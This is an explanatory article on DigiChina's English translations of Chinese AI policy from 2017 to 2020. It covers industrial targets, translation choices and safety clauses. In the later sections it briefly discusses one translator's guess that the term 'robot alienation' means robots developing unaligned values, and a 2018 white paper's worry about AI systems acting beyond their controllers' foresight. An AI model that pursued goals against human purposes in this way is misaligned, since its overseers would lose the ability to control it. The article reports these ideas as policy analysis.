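# DigiChina's translations of Chinese AI policy, 2017 to 2020

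## DigiChina and the Chinese AI documents it translated

DigiChina is a project at Stanford University that translates Chinese technology policy into English and publishes commentary on it. It began work in 2017, and one of its first major translations was the plan China's cabinet, the State Council, released that year to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Over the next three years, DigiChina translated, in whole or in part, four of the further documents that Chinese ministries, institutes and expert groups issued on the AI industry, technical standards and ethics. Other translators produced English versions of two more documents from those years, the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 and the standards guidelines of 2020.

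### From New America to Stanford

DigiChina's founders worked at various think tanks, consultancies and universities, and shared an interest in explaining Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who could not read them. They included Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School's China Center, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster said the group collaborated informally before approaching New America, a think tank in Washington. He had often heard people in Washington say that Chinese technology policy was all secret. He thought this was mostly wrong because, although the political system is opaque, a great deal is public for anyone who reads Chinese.

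In June 2019, New America announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center (New America, 2019). Ian Wallace, who directed New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, said the project needed a university partner to reach its potential. New work has appeared only at Stanford since March 2021, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021), and in October 2021 Stanford republished all DigiChina work dating back to 2017. Only the Stanford copies are now revised, so the Stanford copy is the one to cite when a translation exists in both places.

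By the time of the Stanford interview, shortly before the 2020 US election, more than 40 people had contributed to DigiChina, and it had published over 80 translations and analyses. Early funding came from an AI ethics initiative run by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. DigiChina now lists the Ford Foundation as its major funder.

The project is still active. In December 2025 DigiChina published a report on China's open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 it has also run forums in which invited specialists each write a short response to an event, including DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* and DigiChina's *Forum* on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Fairly few people do this work. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the 15th Five-Year Plan has entries by Paul Triolo, one of the 2017 translators,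 and Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the other main source of Chinese AI documents in English.

### How the translators work

Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Elsa Kania translated the State Council's plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published the whole text in *Full Translation* twelve days after the plan's release. They thanked an outside reader, John Costello, for comments, took responsibility for any errors and gave an e-mail address for corrections. Later teams were smaller, typically one or two translators and an editor.

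The translators often add a subject or connecting word in square brackets where the Chinese leaves it out, as in "[and China] must accelerate the rapid application of AI". The 2019 translations also use "safe/secure" or "secure/safe" for *anquan*, which covers both ideas.

Analysis usually appears next to the translation, under its own authors' names. For example, Jeffrey Ding's excerpts from a white paper on AI standards came out on the same day as *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), which explained why the white paper mattered. The analysis gives its authors' views rather than a shared DigiChina position, so citations need to name the authors. The four translators of the 2017 plan agreed on an English text but gave three different readings of it, which DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later summarised. One reading treated the plan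 as a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot". Another saw it as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters, though one with real foresight about governance. The third took it as a detailed programme that might end with China overtaking the United States.

### Who uses the translations

Other institutions have tended to use DigiChina's translations rather than make their own. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reprinted the 2017 plan in its series of Chinese documents, with thanks to DigiChina, New America and Stanford. CSET has its own translators, but the notes to its *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation in the New Generation* refer readers to DigiChina for the 2017 plan and the industry ministry's action plan. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* also refers readers to DigiChina for the 2017 plan. The closing principle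 in *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, matches DigiChina's wording exactly. People who work on AI safety use the translations too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, cites the 2017 translation in the first footnote of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

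Readers in quite different fields base much of what they believe about these documents on the same English wording, and a later correction may not reach them. The title of the 2017 plan is a minor example, though missing a correction to a passage about risk could matter more. The translators first called the plan "Next Generation". In October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation", to match DigiChina's other writing, and noted the change at the top of the text. The introduction to the Air Force reprint, China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, still has "Next Generation" in its first sentence, although the headline above it has "New". CSET's notes link to the New America pages, which DigiChina no longer revises.

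### Kinds of document and how far they bind

Most of these texts came from two ministries and the bodies they set up or supervise. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the drafting of the 2017 plan and later set up the expert committee that wrote the Governance Principles. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wrote the action plan for the AI industry. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), one of MIIT's research institutes, compiled the white paper on standards. The documents differ greatly in authority, though they all sound official in English.

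**A State Council plan** ranks highest among these types of document. It sets national goals and guides ministries and local governments, but it is not a law that a company could break. Creemers and colleagues called the 2017 plan an "aspirational document", and the plan lists the "initial establishment" of AI laws and regulations among its goals for 2025.

**A ministry's action plan** turns part of a State Council plan into nearer-term targets for one sector. Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Translation*, presented MIIT's plan as one of several that fleshed out the State Council's. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, lists it under "departmental regulatory documents" in its *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021), though the plan is less strict than that label suggests. Its targets describe what Chinese products should be able to do by 2020.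 The state pursued them partly through a follow-up work plan in 2018, which CSET translated. The work plan listed 16 product areas and included forms for companies to apply for government support, so companies that ignored the targets risked missing out on that support.

The white paper on AI standards is not binding, but it is useful evidence because it records what the people who would go on to draft standards thought the standards should cover. It drew on more than 30 academic and industry organisations, and its authors described it as an "initial link" between technology, industry and standardisation that they would keep revising. English accounts differ a little on whose paper it is. The editor's introduction to Ding (2018), in *Translation*, credits it to the national standards agency, with CESI overseeing the work. The notes to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White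 Paper* are more exact, listing CESI as the "compiling unit" and a department of the standards agency as the "guidance unit".

The Governance Principles are an expert committee's advice, backed by a ministry. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists seven committee members, five from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from the companies JD.com and Megvii. The chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, described the committee's job as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. The principles set out what parties "should" do and attach no penalty. The English translation of the committee's name affects how official the document appears. The version in the state newspaper China Daily, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives the author as the "National Governance Committee for the New Generation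 Artificial Intelligence", while DigiChina's translation uses "Expert Committee". A reader who saw only the China Daily version could easily mistake the advisory panel for a government body.

Two other ethics texts from that spring were less closely tied to the state. The Beijing AI Principles came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) together with universities, research institutes and an industry group. The draft Joint Pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which another institute under MIIT helped launch. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge calls the alliance "pseudo-official". The pledge sets out commitments by organisations that choose to sign it.

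A **standards guideline** is an instruction about which standards to write. China's national standards agency and four other government bodies issued one in August 2020. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* gives the guideline's purpose as guiding the drafting and coordination of national, industry and group standards. It contains little that an engineer could comply with directly, since any technical requirements would come later, in the individual standards.

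| Document | Issuer | Date | English text | Translators | Translated by DigiChina? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 plan) | State Council | 20 July 2017 | 1 August 2017 | Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania | In full |
| Three-year action plan for the AI industry, 2018–2020 | MIIT | 12 or 14 December 2017 | 26 January 2018 | Triolo and Kania; editor Webster | In full |
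| White Paper on AI Standardization | CESI, guided by the national standards agency | January 2018 | 20 June 2018 | Ding; editor Triolo | Excerpts (sections 3.3 and 3.4); full text from CSET |
| Beijing AI Principles | BAAI with universities, institutes and an industry group | 25 or 28 May 2019 | Late May 2019 | Official English version | No |
| Joint Pledge on AI industry self-discipline (draft) | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | 31 May 2019 | 17 June 2019 | DigiChina | In full |
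| Governance Principles | Expert committee set up by MOST | 17 June 2019 | 17 June 2019 | DigiChina | In full |
| Guidelines for a national system of AI standards (the 2020 guidelines) | National standards agency and four other bodies | August 2020 | About November 2021 | CSET | No known version |

Triolo and Kania's translation of the action plan is headed 12 December, while SESEC gives 14 December. DigiChina gave 28 May for the Beijing AI Principles, but a Xinhua report of 26 May, carried by China Daily as *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), had already described their launch on Saturday 25 May. DigiChina did not need to translate the principles because they came out with an official English version, as Tai and Webster (2019) noted in *DigiChina Digest*. The date for the English text of the 2020 guidelines is inferred from CSET's version, which includes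 a currency conversion at the rate of 15 November 2021.

### Development first

All but the last of these documents come from a period when the Chinese government mostly wanted AI to grow. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, call it the "Go-Go Era" and date it from the 2017 plan to early 2020. It is the first of their four eras. They argue that policy shifts from one era to the next because China's leaders use technology to produce growth and leave companies fairly free when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten control when they feel strong.

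According to this account, China's leaders thought in 2017 that the country was behind in AI. But they were encouraged by 5G, where Huawei and ZTE had made much progress through state-led development. They understood AI mainly through particular uses such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, so it looked to them like another industry of a kind in which China had already competed well. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinated the work, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, played only a marginal part. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies and competed for companies by offering research parks and subsidies.

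Chinese start-ups took 11 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2016 and 48 per cent in 2017, when American start-ups took 38 per cent. The plan can't account for the whole increase, because it came out in late July, when more than half of 2017 was over. Singer and Sheehan's evidence suggests that it played a more modest role, directing an existing funding system towards AI. Chinese governments created an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018.

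Singer and Sheehan also describe the period as one of "minimal regulation". This is accurate for rules about AI as such, but less so if rules on data and networks count. China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, and Tai and Webster listed a series of draft rules from May and June 2019 alone. One of those drafts would have required services that target content by algorithm to label it and let users opt out. Singer and Sheehan do acknowledge that worries about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were growing towards the end of the period, and that regulators made some preliminary responses.

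In their account, the next era, the "Crackdown Era", begins in 2020. The economy seemed able to bear stricter rules, Chinese firms led the world market in face recognition, and the Cyberspace Administration replaced MOST as the dominant agency. The guidelines of August 2020 belong to this era, and the Cyberspace Administration is among the bodies that issued them. The earlier documents date from years when the science and industry ministries were in charge, so it is not surprising that they deal more with chips, products and market size than with restraint.

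## The industrial targets of 2017 and how DigiChina read them

### Three steps to 2030

The 2017 plan has three steps. By 2020 China should be level with the most advanced countries in AI, by 2025 some of its technologies should lead the world, and by 2030 it should be the "primary AI innovation center". For each step, the plan also sets separate minimum sizes for a "core" AI industry and for the related industries that this core industry would help to grow.

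| Target year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Growth of the core needed since the last target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | About 22% a year |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | About 20% a year |

The growth rates are compound annual averages over each five-year period. For example, (400/150)^(1/5) is about 1.22, or 22% growth a year. These rates are fast but believable for a young industry. The 2020 target was harder to reach. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) compared it with an estimate from iiMedia, a Chinese market research firm, which put the AI industry's 2017 output at about 15 billion yuan. On that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years, more than doubling each year. Ding warned that the State Council may have started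 from a different number.

The plan does not define the core industry, so it is hard to say what the targets cover. Ding's best guess came from a 2016 plan by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. That plan separates core technologies, such as deep learning, chips and computer vision, from products such as smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots.

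Readers will also misunderstand the target if they take the "scale" of the industry to mean its market size or contribution to GDP. "Scale" is DigiChina's translation and is close to the Chinese, but Ding preferred "gross output", meaning all sales, including sales from one company to another. If a chip maker sells a chip for 100 yuan and a camera maker puts it in a camera that sells for 500, gross output is 600 yuan, though customers have bought only 500 yuan's worth of cameras.

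The drafters claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in research papers and patents, but they were also frank about its weaknesses. In Creemers and colleagues' translation, they wrote that China lacked "major original results" in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, had far too few top researchers, and urgently needed to improve its policies, regulations and standards.

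The plan's research programme follows the formula "1 + N". The "1" is a megaproject (a large state research programme with its own funding) on basic theory and widely shared technologies. The "N" stands for other national programmes that would take on more AI work, including an older megaproject on chips and basic software. According to Ding, officials had already added AI to the list of megaprojects in February 2017, five months before the plan. The megaproject went ahead, and a draft call for proposals for 2020, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, would require one group of researchers to build a brain-inspired network of at least a million neurons that could learn from roughly a tenth of the usual labelled data without performing worse.

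The plan also has a short section on "military-civilian integration", which has no figures or deadlines. Research institutes, universities, companies and military industry units should set up regular channels of communication, and technology should move in both directions between civilian and military use. AI should support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment". "Military deduction" is a very literal translation of a Chinese term for war-gaming, a meaning English readers could easily miss.

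### Product targets for 2020

MIIT's action plan turned the first step into targets for particular products. According to Ding, the ministry convened 30 leading companies to develop the indicators. This probably made the targets realistic, but it also meant that companies helped set targets they would later have to meet.

The action plan covers eight product groups, along with sensors, chips, open-source software and factory equipment. The table gives the main target for each product group and for chips, in Triolo and Kania's translation. One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second.

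| Product | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Connected vehicles | A platform that supports "highly autonomous driving" |
| Service robots | Mass production, and demonstrations of over 20 applications |
| Drones | Camera stabilisers precise to 0.005 degrees |
| Medical imaging | Over 95% detection, under 1% false negatives, under 5% false positives |
| Face recognition | Over 97% detection and over 90% correct recognition in "complex dynamic scenes" |
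| Speech recognition | 96% average accuracy in Chinese, and over 92% from five metres away |
| Translation | Over 85% accuracy between Chinese and English |
| Smart home | Smart TVs at over 90% of the market |
| Chips for training AI | 128 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, and over 1 TFLOPS per watt |

Many of these figures look more exact than they are. The medical imaging target, for example, combines a detection rate of 95 per cent with a false negative rate below 1 per cent. A false negative is a missed case, so any system that meets the second requirement detects over 99 per cent of cases, and the 95 per cent target has no effect.

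Both targets could matter if the ministry was measuring two different things. The false-negative limit may have referred to missed cases as a share of everyone scanned. If doctors scan 10,000 people and 1,000 of them are ill, a 1 per cent limit allows almost 100 misses, which makes the 95 per cent detection target stricter. Or detection might refer to single lesions and false negatives to whole patients. The action plan doesn't specify which measures apply or which test images to use, so a company could choose whichever interpretation suited its product.

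The false positive target is also weaker than it sounds. If one person in 100 is ill, a system that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people produces about five false alarms for every correct alarm.

Another target seems to have been mistranslated. In the English text, smart factories should reduce their rate of defective products and their "energy utilization rate" by 10 per cent. In Chinese industrial policy, an energy utilisation rate normally means efficiency, the share of energy that does useful work. Lowering it would make factories more wasteful, while every other target in the passage is an improvement. The ministry almost certainly wanted the rate to rise by 10 per cent, or energy use to fall. The line is worth checking against MIIT's Chinese text before citing it.

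### How DigiChina's analysts read the plan

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, disagreed among themselves mainly about how much the plan itself would change.

Rogier Creemers thought the plan was a product of China's development planning system, in which the leadership names a basic tension in society and officials derive a long series of smaller problems from it. At that time the tension was the gap between people's needs and the country's productivity. He said the plan was more like "a Santa's list" than a moonshot, because the Moon landing had one simple goal. He thought it gave little idea of how to reach its goals beyond spending money, and that some phrases were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He still expected the state to put considerable resources into it. He also warned against reading it as a bid for world domination, since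 its drafters were mostly concerned with domestic problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that MOST was losing influence and had used the plan to stay relevant. The plan ties AI to almost every other state research programme and sets up an office within MOST to carry it out. Triolo and Webster doubted that officials would lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. But they called the plan's attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

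Elsa Kania took the plan's ambitions more literally. She argued that the plan was more than rhetoric because it came with a detailed research agenda, sustained attention and significant funding. She thought China might pass the United States and lead the world in AI. She also gave the military section more weight than her colleagues did, although she noted that moving breakthroughs between civilian and military use would not be simple.

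Seven months later, some evidence had appeared of how the state was carrying out the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, argued that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. MOST now led an office with 15 other agencies, and three military organisations had seats in it. The ministry had also named a "national team" of four companies: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. All four were already doing this work, and Triolo and Goodrich remarked that officials seemed keen to take credit for it.

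They were most doubtful about chips. Large Chinese companies ran their AI on foreign chips, and China's only state-backed maker of graphics processors was about ten years behind. The state was spending over 40 billion dollars on memory chips and chip factories, but they saw no serious effort to catch up in the processors that AI needs most. Goodrich worked for the American chip makers' trade association, which had an interest in the subject, but the plan's drafters had admitted the same weakness.

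Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, not DigiChina, published Ding's report in March 2018. In it, Ding disputed the common view that Chinese AI policy was "top-down and monolithic". He noted that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council's plan came out. He also described rivalry between ministries. The NDRC's 2016 plan had put four agencies in charge of the AI industry, but the 2017 plan gave the new office to MOST and did not mention the other three. MIIT then issued its own action plan. Ding thought the central government played an important guiding role, but that ministries, cities, companies and laboratories were all pursuing their own interests under its guidance.

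Ding also built an index of AI capability from measures of chips, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 to America's 33 and led only in data. The two countries would score equally only if data counted for more than four times as much as each of the other measures. Ding called the index a first estimate, and it depends heavily on the measures he could find for both countries.

In October 2019 DigiChina published *AI Policy and China*, a report by 14 specialists. Several of them were more pessimistic than Kania had been. Jordan Schneider asked whether China faced an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), by Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner, described how much Chinese developers depended on American tools. Most used Google's or Facebook's software to build their models, and Baidu's alternative had a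 tenth to a third as much activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Most Chinese AI chips could run finished models but not train new ones.

Laskai and Toner did not think China was bound to stay dependent. In April 2018 the United States had restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which persuaded many Chinese researchers and companies that they needed their own technology. Laskai and Toner concluded that American policy might be the decisive factor, because if the United States closed off its technology, China would have good reason to build its own, whatever it took.

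In DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020), Karman Lucero questioned the praise for the plan's approach to regulation. Lucero argued that regulating AI takes room to experiment, and that the Communist Party was taking that room away. Officials who feared making a political mistake often found it safest to do nothing. China had no national law on the safety of self-driving cars, for example, while 40 American states already had laws or executive orders on them.

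### What became of the targets

By the official count, China easily met its targets for the core industry. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, reported that the AI industry was worth 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, about twice the target, citing the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under MIIT. In March 2026 MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and above the target for 2030. If the two figures measure the same thing, the industry grew by about 32 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, well above the 22 per cent needed to meet the plan's targets.

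They may not, because the 2020 report refers to the "AI industry" without the word "core". Private estimates were also much lower. iiMedia Research's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020) put the core industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019, while CAICT's figures imply about 263 billion, five times as much. Ding used an iiMedia estimate as the starting point for his tenfold rise, so iiMedia's figures are the natural ones to compare with it. By those figures, the industry would have had to almost triple in 2020 to reach the target.

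The official figures for later years also vary. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* put the core industry above 900 billion yuan in 2024. But the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the capital's share at nearly 350 billion yuan and called this half the national total, implying a total of about 700 billion. Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025) reported that a national industry conference in December 2025 put that year's figure at over 1 trillion yuan, which is compatible with the minister's later, more precise figure.

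The official total for 2025 is so far above the 400 billion target that a gap like the one between Beijing and CAICT would not change the result. A fivefold gap like the one in 2019 would change it, because the total would fall to about 240 billion. The target was therefore probably met, but the margin depends on what the count includes. Most of the official figures come from MIIT or its institute, and MIIT's job is to promote the industry. The figures also leave out related industries, for which the plan set much larger targets.

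Few of the product targets can be checked. Speech recognition has the clearest result. *人工智能：部分技术开始引领*, published in the trade paper China Electronics News in December 2019, reported that the main Chinese platforms, including Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou, all had accuracy above 97 per cent, against a target of 96. But it did not name a common test, and accuracy depends heavily on background noise, accents and distance from the microphone. The action plan's target is an average across several settings, which is harder to achieve than a high score on clear recordings.

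The chip target is easier to check because it has units. Laskai and Toner noted that Huawei announced its first chip for training AI in August 2019. Huawei gave its speed as 256 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the target, and its maximum power consumption as 310 watts. This comes to about 0.8 TFLOPS per watt, so on Huawei's own figures the chip met the speed target but missed the efficiency target.

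Market surveys could show whether China met the target for smart TVs, and manufacturers' specifications could do the same for drones. For face recognition, translation and medical imaging, MIIT would have had to publish the test along with the score. Without a test, a reader learns very little about what the products could do from a claim that China met these targets.

### How the readings held up

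Reaching the money targets doesn't show that the plan caused the growth. Triolo and Goodrich found that companies were already investing heavily before the plan came out, and large language models, which now account for part of the industry's sales, were not on the market in 2017. DigiChina later described the targets as "educated guesses", which seems fair.

Triolo and Webster were right that MOST was in decline, since the Cyberspace Administration displaced it around 2020. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan names the NDRC as the agency in charge of AI+, China's more recent plan to spread AI through the economy. These shifts in control between agencies also support Ding's argument. Leiden Asia Centre (2025) still found Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested", with many actors involved, despite the national government's influence.

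Triolo and Webster's judgement on regulation has held up better than Lucero's. The Cyberspace Administration led the work on binding national rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, about two years after Lucero's article. Lucero had pointed out that this agency reports directly to the Party's Central Committee, and saw this as a sign of the centralisation that was making other officials afraid to act. In this case centralisation seems to have produced rules faster, though that doesn't address Lucero's worry about the lack of independent voices in Chinese AI policy.

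Creemers's description of a wish list fits the 2017 text better than it fits what the state did later. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that researches China, found that the state now supports each layer of the technology differently. Chips get the most support, while large technology companies are responsible for building Chinese software frameworks. MERICS also links the drive for self-reliance to American export controls, much as Laskai and Toner had predicted.

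Kania's suggestion that China might pass the United States has not come true so far, but it was more accurate than predictions of an AI winter. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* calls it "well-earned conventional wisdom" that China is America's only peer competitor in AI.

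## Safety in the 2017 plan and the 2018 standards white paper

### The plan's clauses on risk

The 2017 plan discusses risk in a warning near the beginning, in its timetable of goals, and in two passages of Part V, which covers "guarantee measures".

The 2017 plan's warning about AI's risks follows paragraphs on competition, the economy and public services. In Creemers and colleagues' translation, AI is a "disruptive technology" that may change employment, violate privacy and challenge international norms, with effects on economic security and social stability. Officials should "minimize risk" while "vigorously developing AI". The translation also lists an "impact on legal and social theories", which makes little sense in English. The Chinese text has *lunli* (伦理, ethics), which the translators seem to have read as *lilun* (理论, theory). The drafters were worried about law and social ethics.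 The same slip occurs near the end of the plan, where ethical challenges became "theoretical" ones. A search of the English text for "ethic" will miss both passages.

The timetable uses the same dates as the plan's growth targets. By 2020 China should have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". By 2025, five years after the industry's first growth target, it should have an initial set of AI laws and be able to assess and control AI risks. By 2030 the laws should be "more comprehensive".

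The first of the two passages in Part V, on law and ethics, lists research and drafting work. It calls on officials to study civil and criminal liability, privacy, and property; set up a system for tracing and accountability; and prepare for emergencies in complex situations. Self-driving cars and service robots come first because they were closest to practical use. Even here, the purpose of safety rules is to lay a legal foundation for "the rapid application of new technology". Rules can serve that purpose because a company can't easily put driverless cars on the road until it knows who pays for a crash.

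Two errors in DigiChina's translation of this passage change who is responsible for what. In DigiChina's text, officials clarify "the main body of AI", but the Chinese term means "legal subject", a person or organisation that can hold rights and duties. The drafters were asking who is legally responsible for what an AI system does, and possibly whether the system itself could be. DigiChina also has an "ethical code of conduct and R&D design for AI products", where the Chinese describes a code for the people who research and design the products. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, correctly has "a code of ethics for R&D designers".

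The other passage in Part V, on supervision and evaluation, starts with national security and state secrets. It then calls for an early warning system, self-discipline by companies, and tougher punishment for misuse of data and invasions of privacy. It also calls for standard tests of AI systems' complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability (how far people can understand why a system does what it does) and economic impact.

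The supervision would have two tiers. Designers would be accountable for how they build a system, and regulators would supervise how people use it. For a self-driving car, the engineers would be responsible for the driving software, and an official body would monitor how the cars behaved on the road. Together the tiers should cover everything from an algorithm's design to its use. The Chinese text gives them equal weight, but this is hard to see in DigiChina's English, which has "application of the supervision of a two-tiered regulatory structure". Here "application" seems to mean putting the structure into effect, so the second tier is lost. The passage doesn't name a regulator or set a penalty for bad design.

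The plan also sets an order for the risks, with officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. In English-language work on AI safety, long-term risk usually means something different, such as people losing control of very capable systems. The plan doesn't define "social ethics", and nothing in this passage clearly refers to that kind of loss of control.

### One word for safety and security

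A translator of these passages has to decide whether the drafters used *anquan* to mean "security" or "safety." "Security" usually suggests protection from people who mean harm, such as spies and hackers, while "safety" suggests protection from accidents and other unintended harm.

DigiChina's translators sometimes chose "safety" and sometimes "security". The opening warning uses "safe, reliable, and controllable". The law and ethics passage uses "safety supervision", but the same four Chinese characters appear as "security supervision" in the heading of the supervision passage, about a page later. Four people shared the work, which may explain the difference. In an analysis published on the same day as the translation, Creemers and colleagues described the plan as including mechanisms for "safety and supervision".

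Later that month Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, posted a new translation of the supervision passage on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai mainly objected that DigiChina had used "security" throughout the passage instead of choosing between "safety" and "security" by context.

| Chinese | DigiChina, 2017 | Wei Dai, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 安全监管和评估体系 | "security supervision and evaluation system" | "safety supervision and evaluation system" |
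| 安全可控 | "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| 安全认证 | "security certification" | "safety certification" |

Dai kept "national security" and "cybersecurity", where the meaning is clear, and used "safety and security" for a general system of protection.

The two translations give very different impressions to a reader who has only the English. DigiChina's version of the passage opens with national security and secrets and repeats "security" throughout, so it looks like a plan to protect the state. "Security certification" sounds like a check that nobody can hack a product. In Dai's version, the Chinese government was planning in 2017 to test AI systems for hazards and certify the ones that passed.

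Dai's version suits most of the passage better, because interpretability and uncertainty are properties of the system itself, and a system can fail on both without an attacker. But no single English word covers everything in the passage, and "safety" can mislead too, particularly on LessWrong, where many readers take "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. The sentence that ends with "safe and controllable" is about jobs and social ethics, not hackers or runaway machines, and the drafters were probably thinking of social order in a broad sense.

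Later translators also varied between "safety" and "security". Ding's 2018 excerpts from the white paper on AI standards used "safety" in the chapter title, but "security" also appears in the chapter, as in "security assurance requirements". In the analysis published with the excerpts, Ding and colleagues printed the Chinese word and noted the other translation. The fifth of the 2019 Governance Principles is 安全可控, which DigiChina had translated as "secure and controllable" in 2017. In 2019 DigiChina used "safe/secure", which is clumsy but shows readers that the Chinese is ambiguous.

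CSET's translators have used both "safety" and "security." Their full version of the white paper has a chapter titled "AI safety issues," but it calls one of the proposed groups of standards "security/ethics standards." DigiChina's analysis calls the same group "safety" and ethics. CSET used "security and ethics" again in its translation of the 2020 guidelines. Chinese officials used the same word in both documents, but a reader who went from DigiChina's account of 2018 to CSET's text of 2020 could easily think that they had lost interest in safety and taken up security.

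### "Robot alienation"

The law and ethics passage also says China should work with other countries on shared problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". Nobody has explained "robot alienation" (机器人异化) well. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs also uses the phrase in its translation, but its sentence is so close to DigiChina's that it adds little as a second opinion.

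Another LessWrong user, the AI researcher David Krueger, asked what the phrase meant. Dai explained that 异 literally means "different" or "abnormal" and 化 means "transform". Chinese writers mostly use the word 异化 for Marx's theory of alienation, in which workers become estranged from their work and what they produce. Dai found few uses of the whole phrase outside the plan, and guessed that it meant robots developing "alien/unaligned values". Krueger passed on a friend's guess that it referred to people who feel alienated because robots have taken their jobs.

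If Dai is right, the State Council listed machines that turn against human purposes as a problem for international cooperation in 2017, which would be early for any government. On the reading from Krueger's friend, the clause is about work. The wording fits Dai's guess somewhat better, because the phrase is next to "safety supervision" and the drafters wrote plainly about employment elsewhere. The phrase could also refer more vaguely to robots that go wrong or that people misuse. Because the drafters did not define it, it is weak evidence that they were worried about AI with goals of its own. "Robot alienation" is best quoted with the original Chinese.

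### The white paper's chapter on safety

The white paper of January 2018 is much more explicit. Its safety chapter begins with the fact that an AI system, once started, makes decisions without further instructions from a controller. Those decisions may have unforeseen consequences, and the designers and manufacturers may be unable to predict the risks of their own product.

The white paper then compared AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear programme needs large facilities, but people with the right skills can build AI products anywhere, without expensive infrastructure. The public can't track what AI programs do, and it is hard to control how far and how fast they spread. Since the usual means of control were missing, the white paper concluded that regulators had to make sure that AI meets ethical requirements.

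The comparison has held up only in part. Training the strongest models now takes huge data centres, which a government can find and count. But many models whose weights have been released can be run by anyone with fairly modest equipment, which is close to the white paper's concern. The step from control to ethics was weak even in 2018, because ethical requirements may guide a careful company but do little about someone who builds a harmful system on purpose.

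The chapter's most interesting claim is that a system's design goals must be consistent with the "interests, ethics, and morals of most humans", because its initial settings determine what it pursues. The system should then make "relatively safe decisions" even in circumstances its designers did not expect. This is close to what English-speaking researchers call the alignment problem, and it is far clearer than anything in the 2017 plan. The chapter does not explain how to find out what most humans want, or how to check that a system has learned it. It then discusses legal liability and the need for shared international rules, which it says China should promote.

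The ethical principles come next. The text has two main ones:

- **Human interests.** AI should ultimately benefit human welfare. The authors warned here about bias, with the example of a university whose admissions software learns from past decisions that were unfair to women and makes the unfairness worse.
- **Liability.** There should be a clear system for deciding who is responsible, both when people develop the technology and when they use it. For development, this requires transparency. For use, it requires "consistency of rights and responsibilities".

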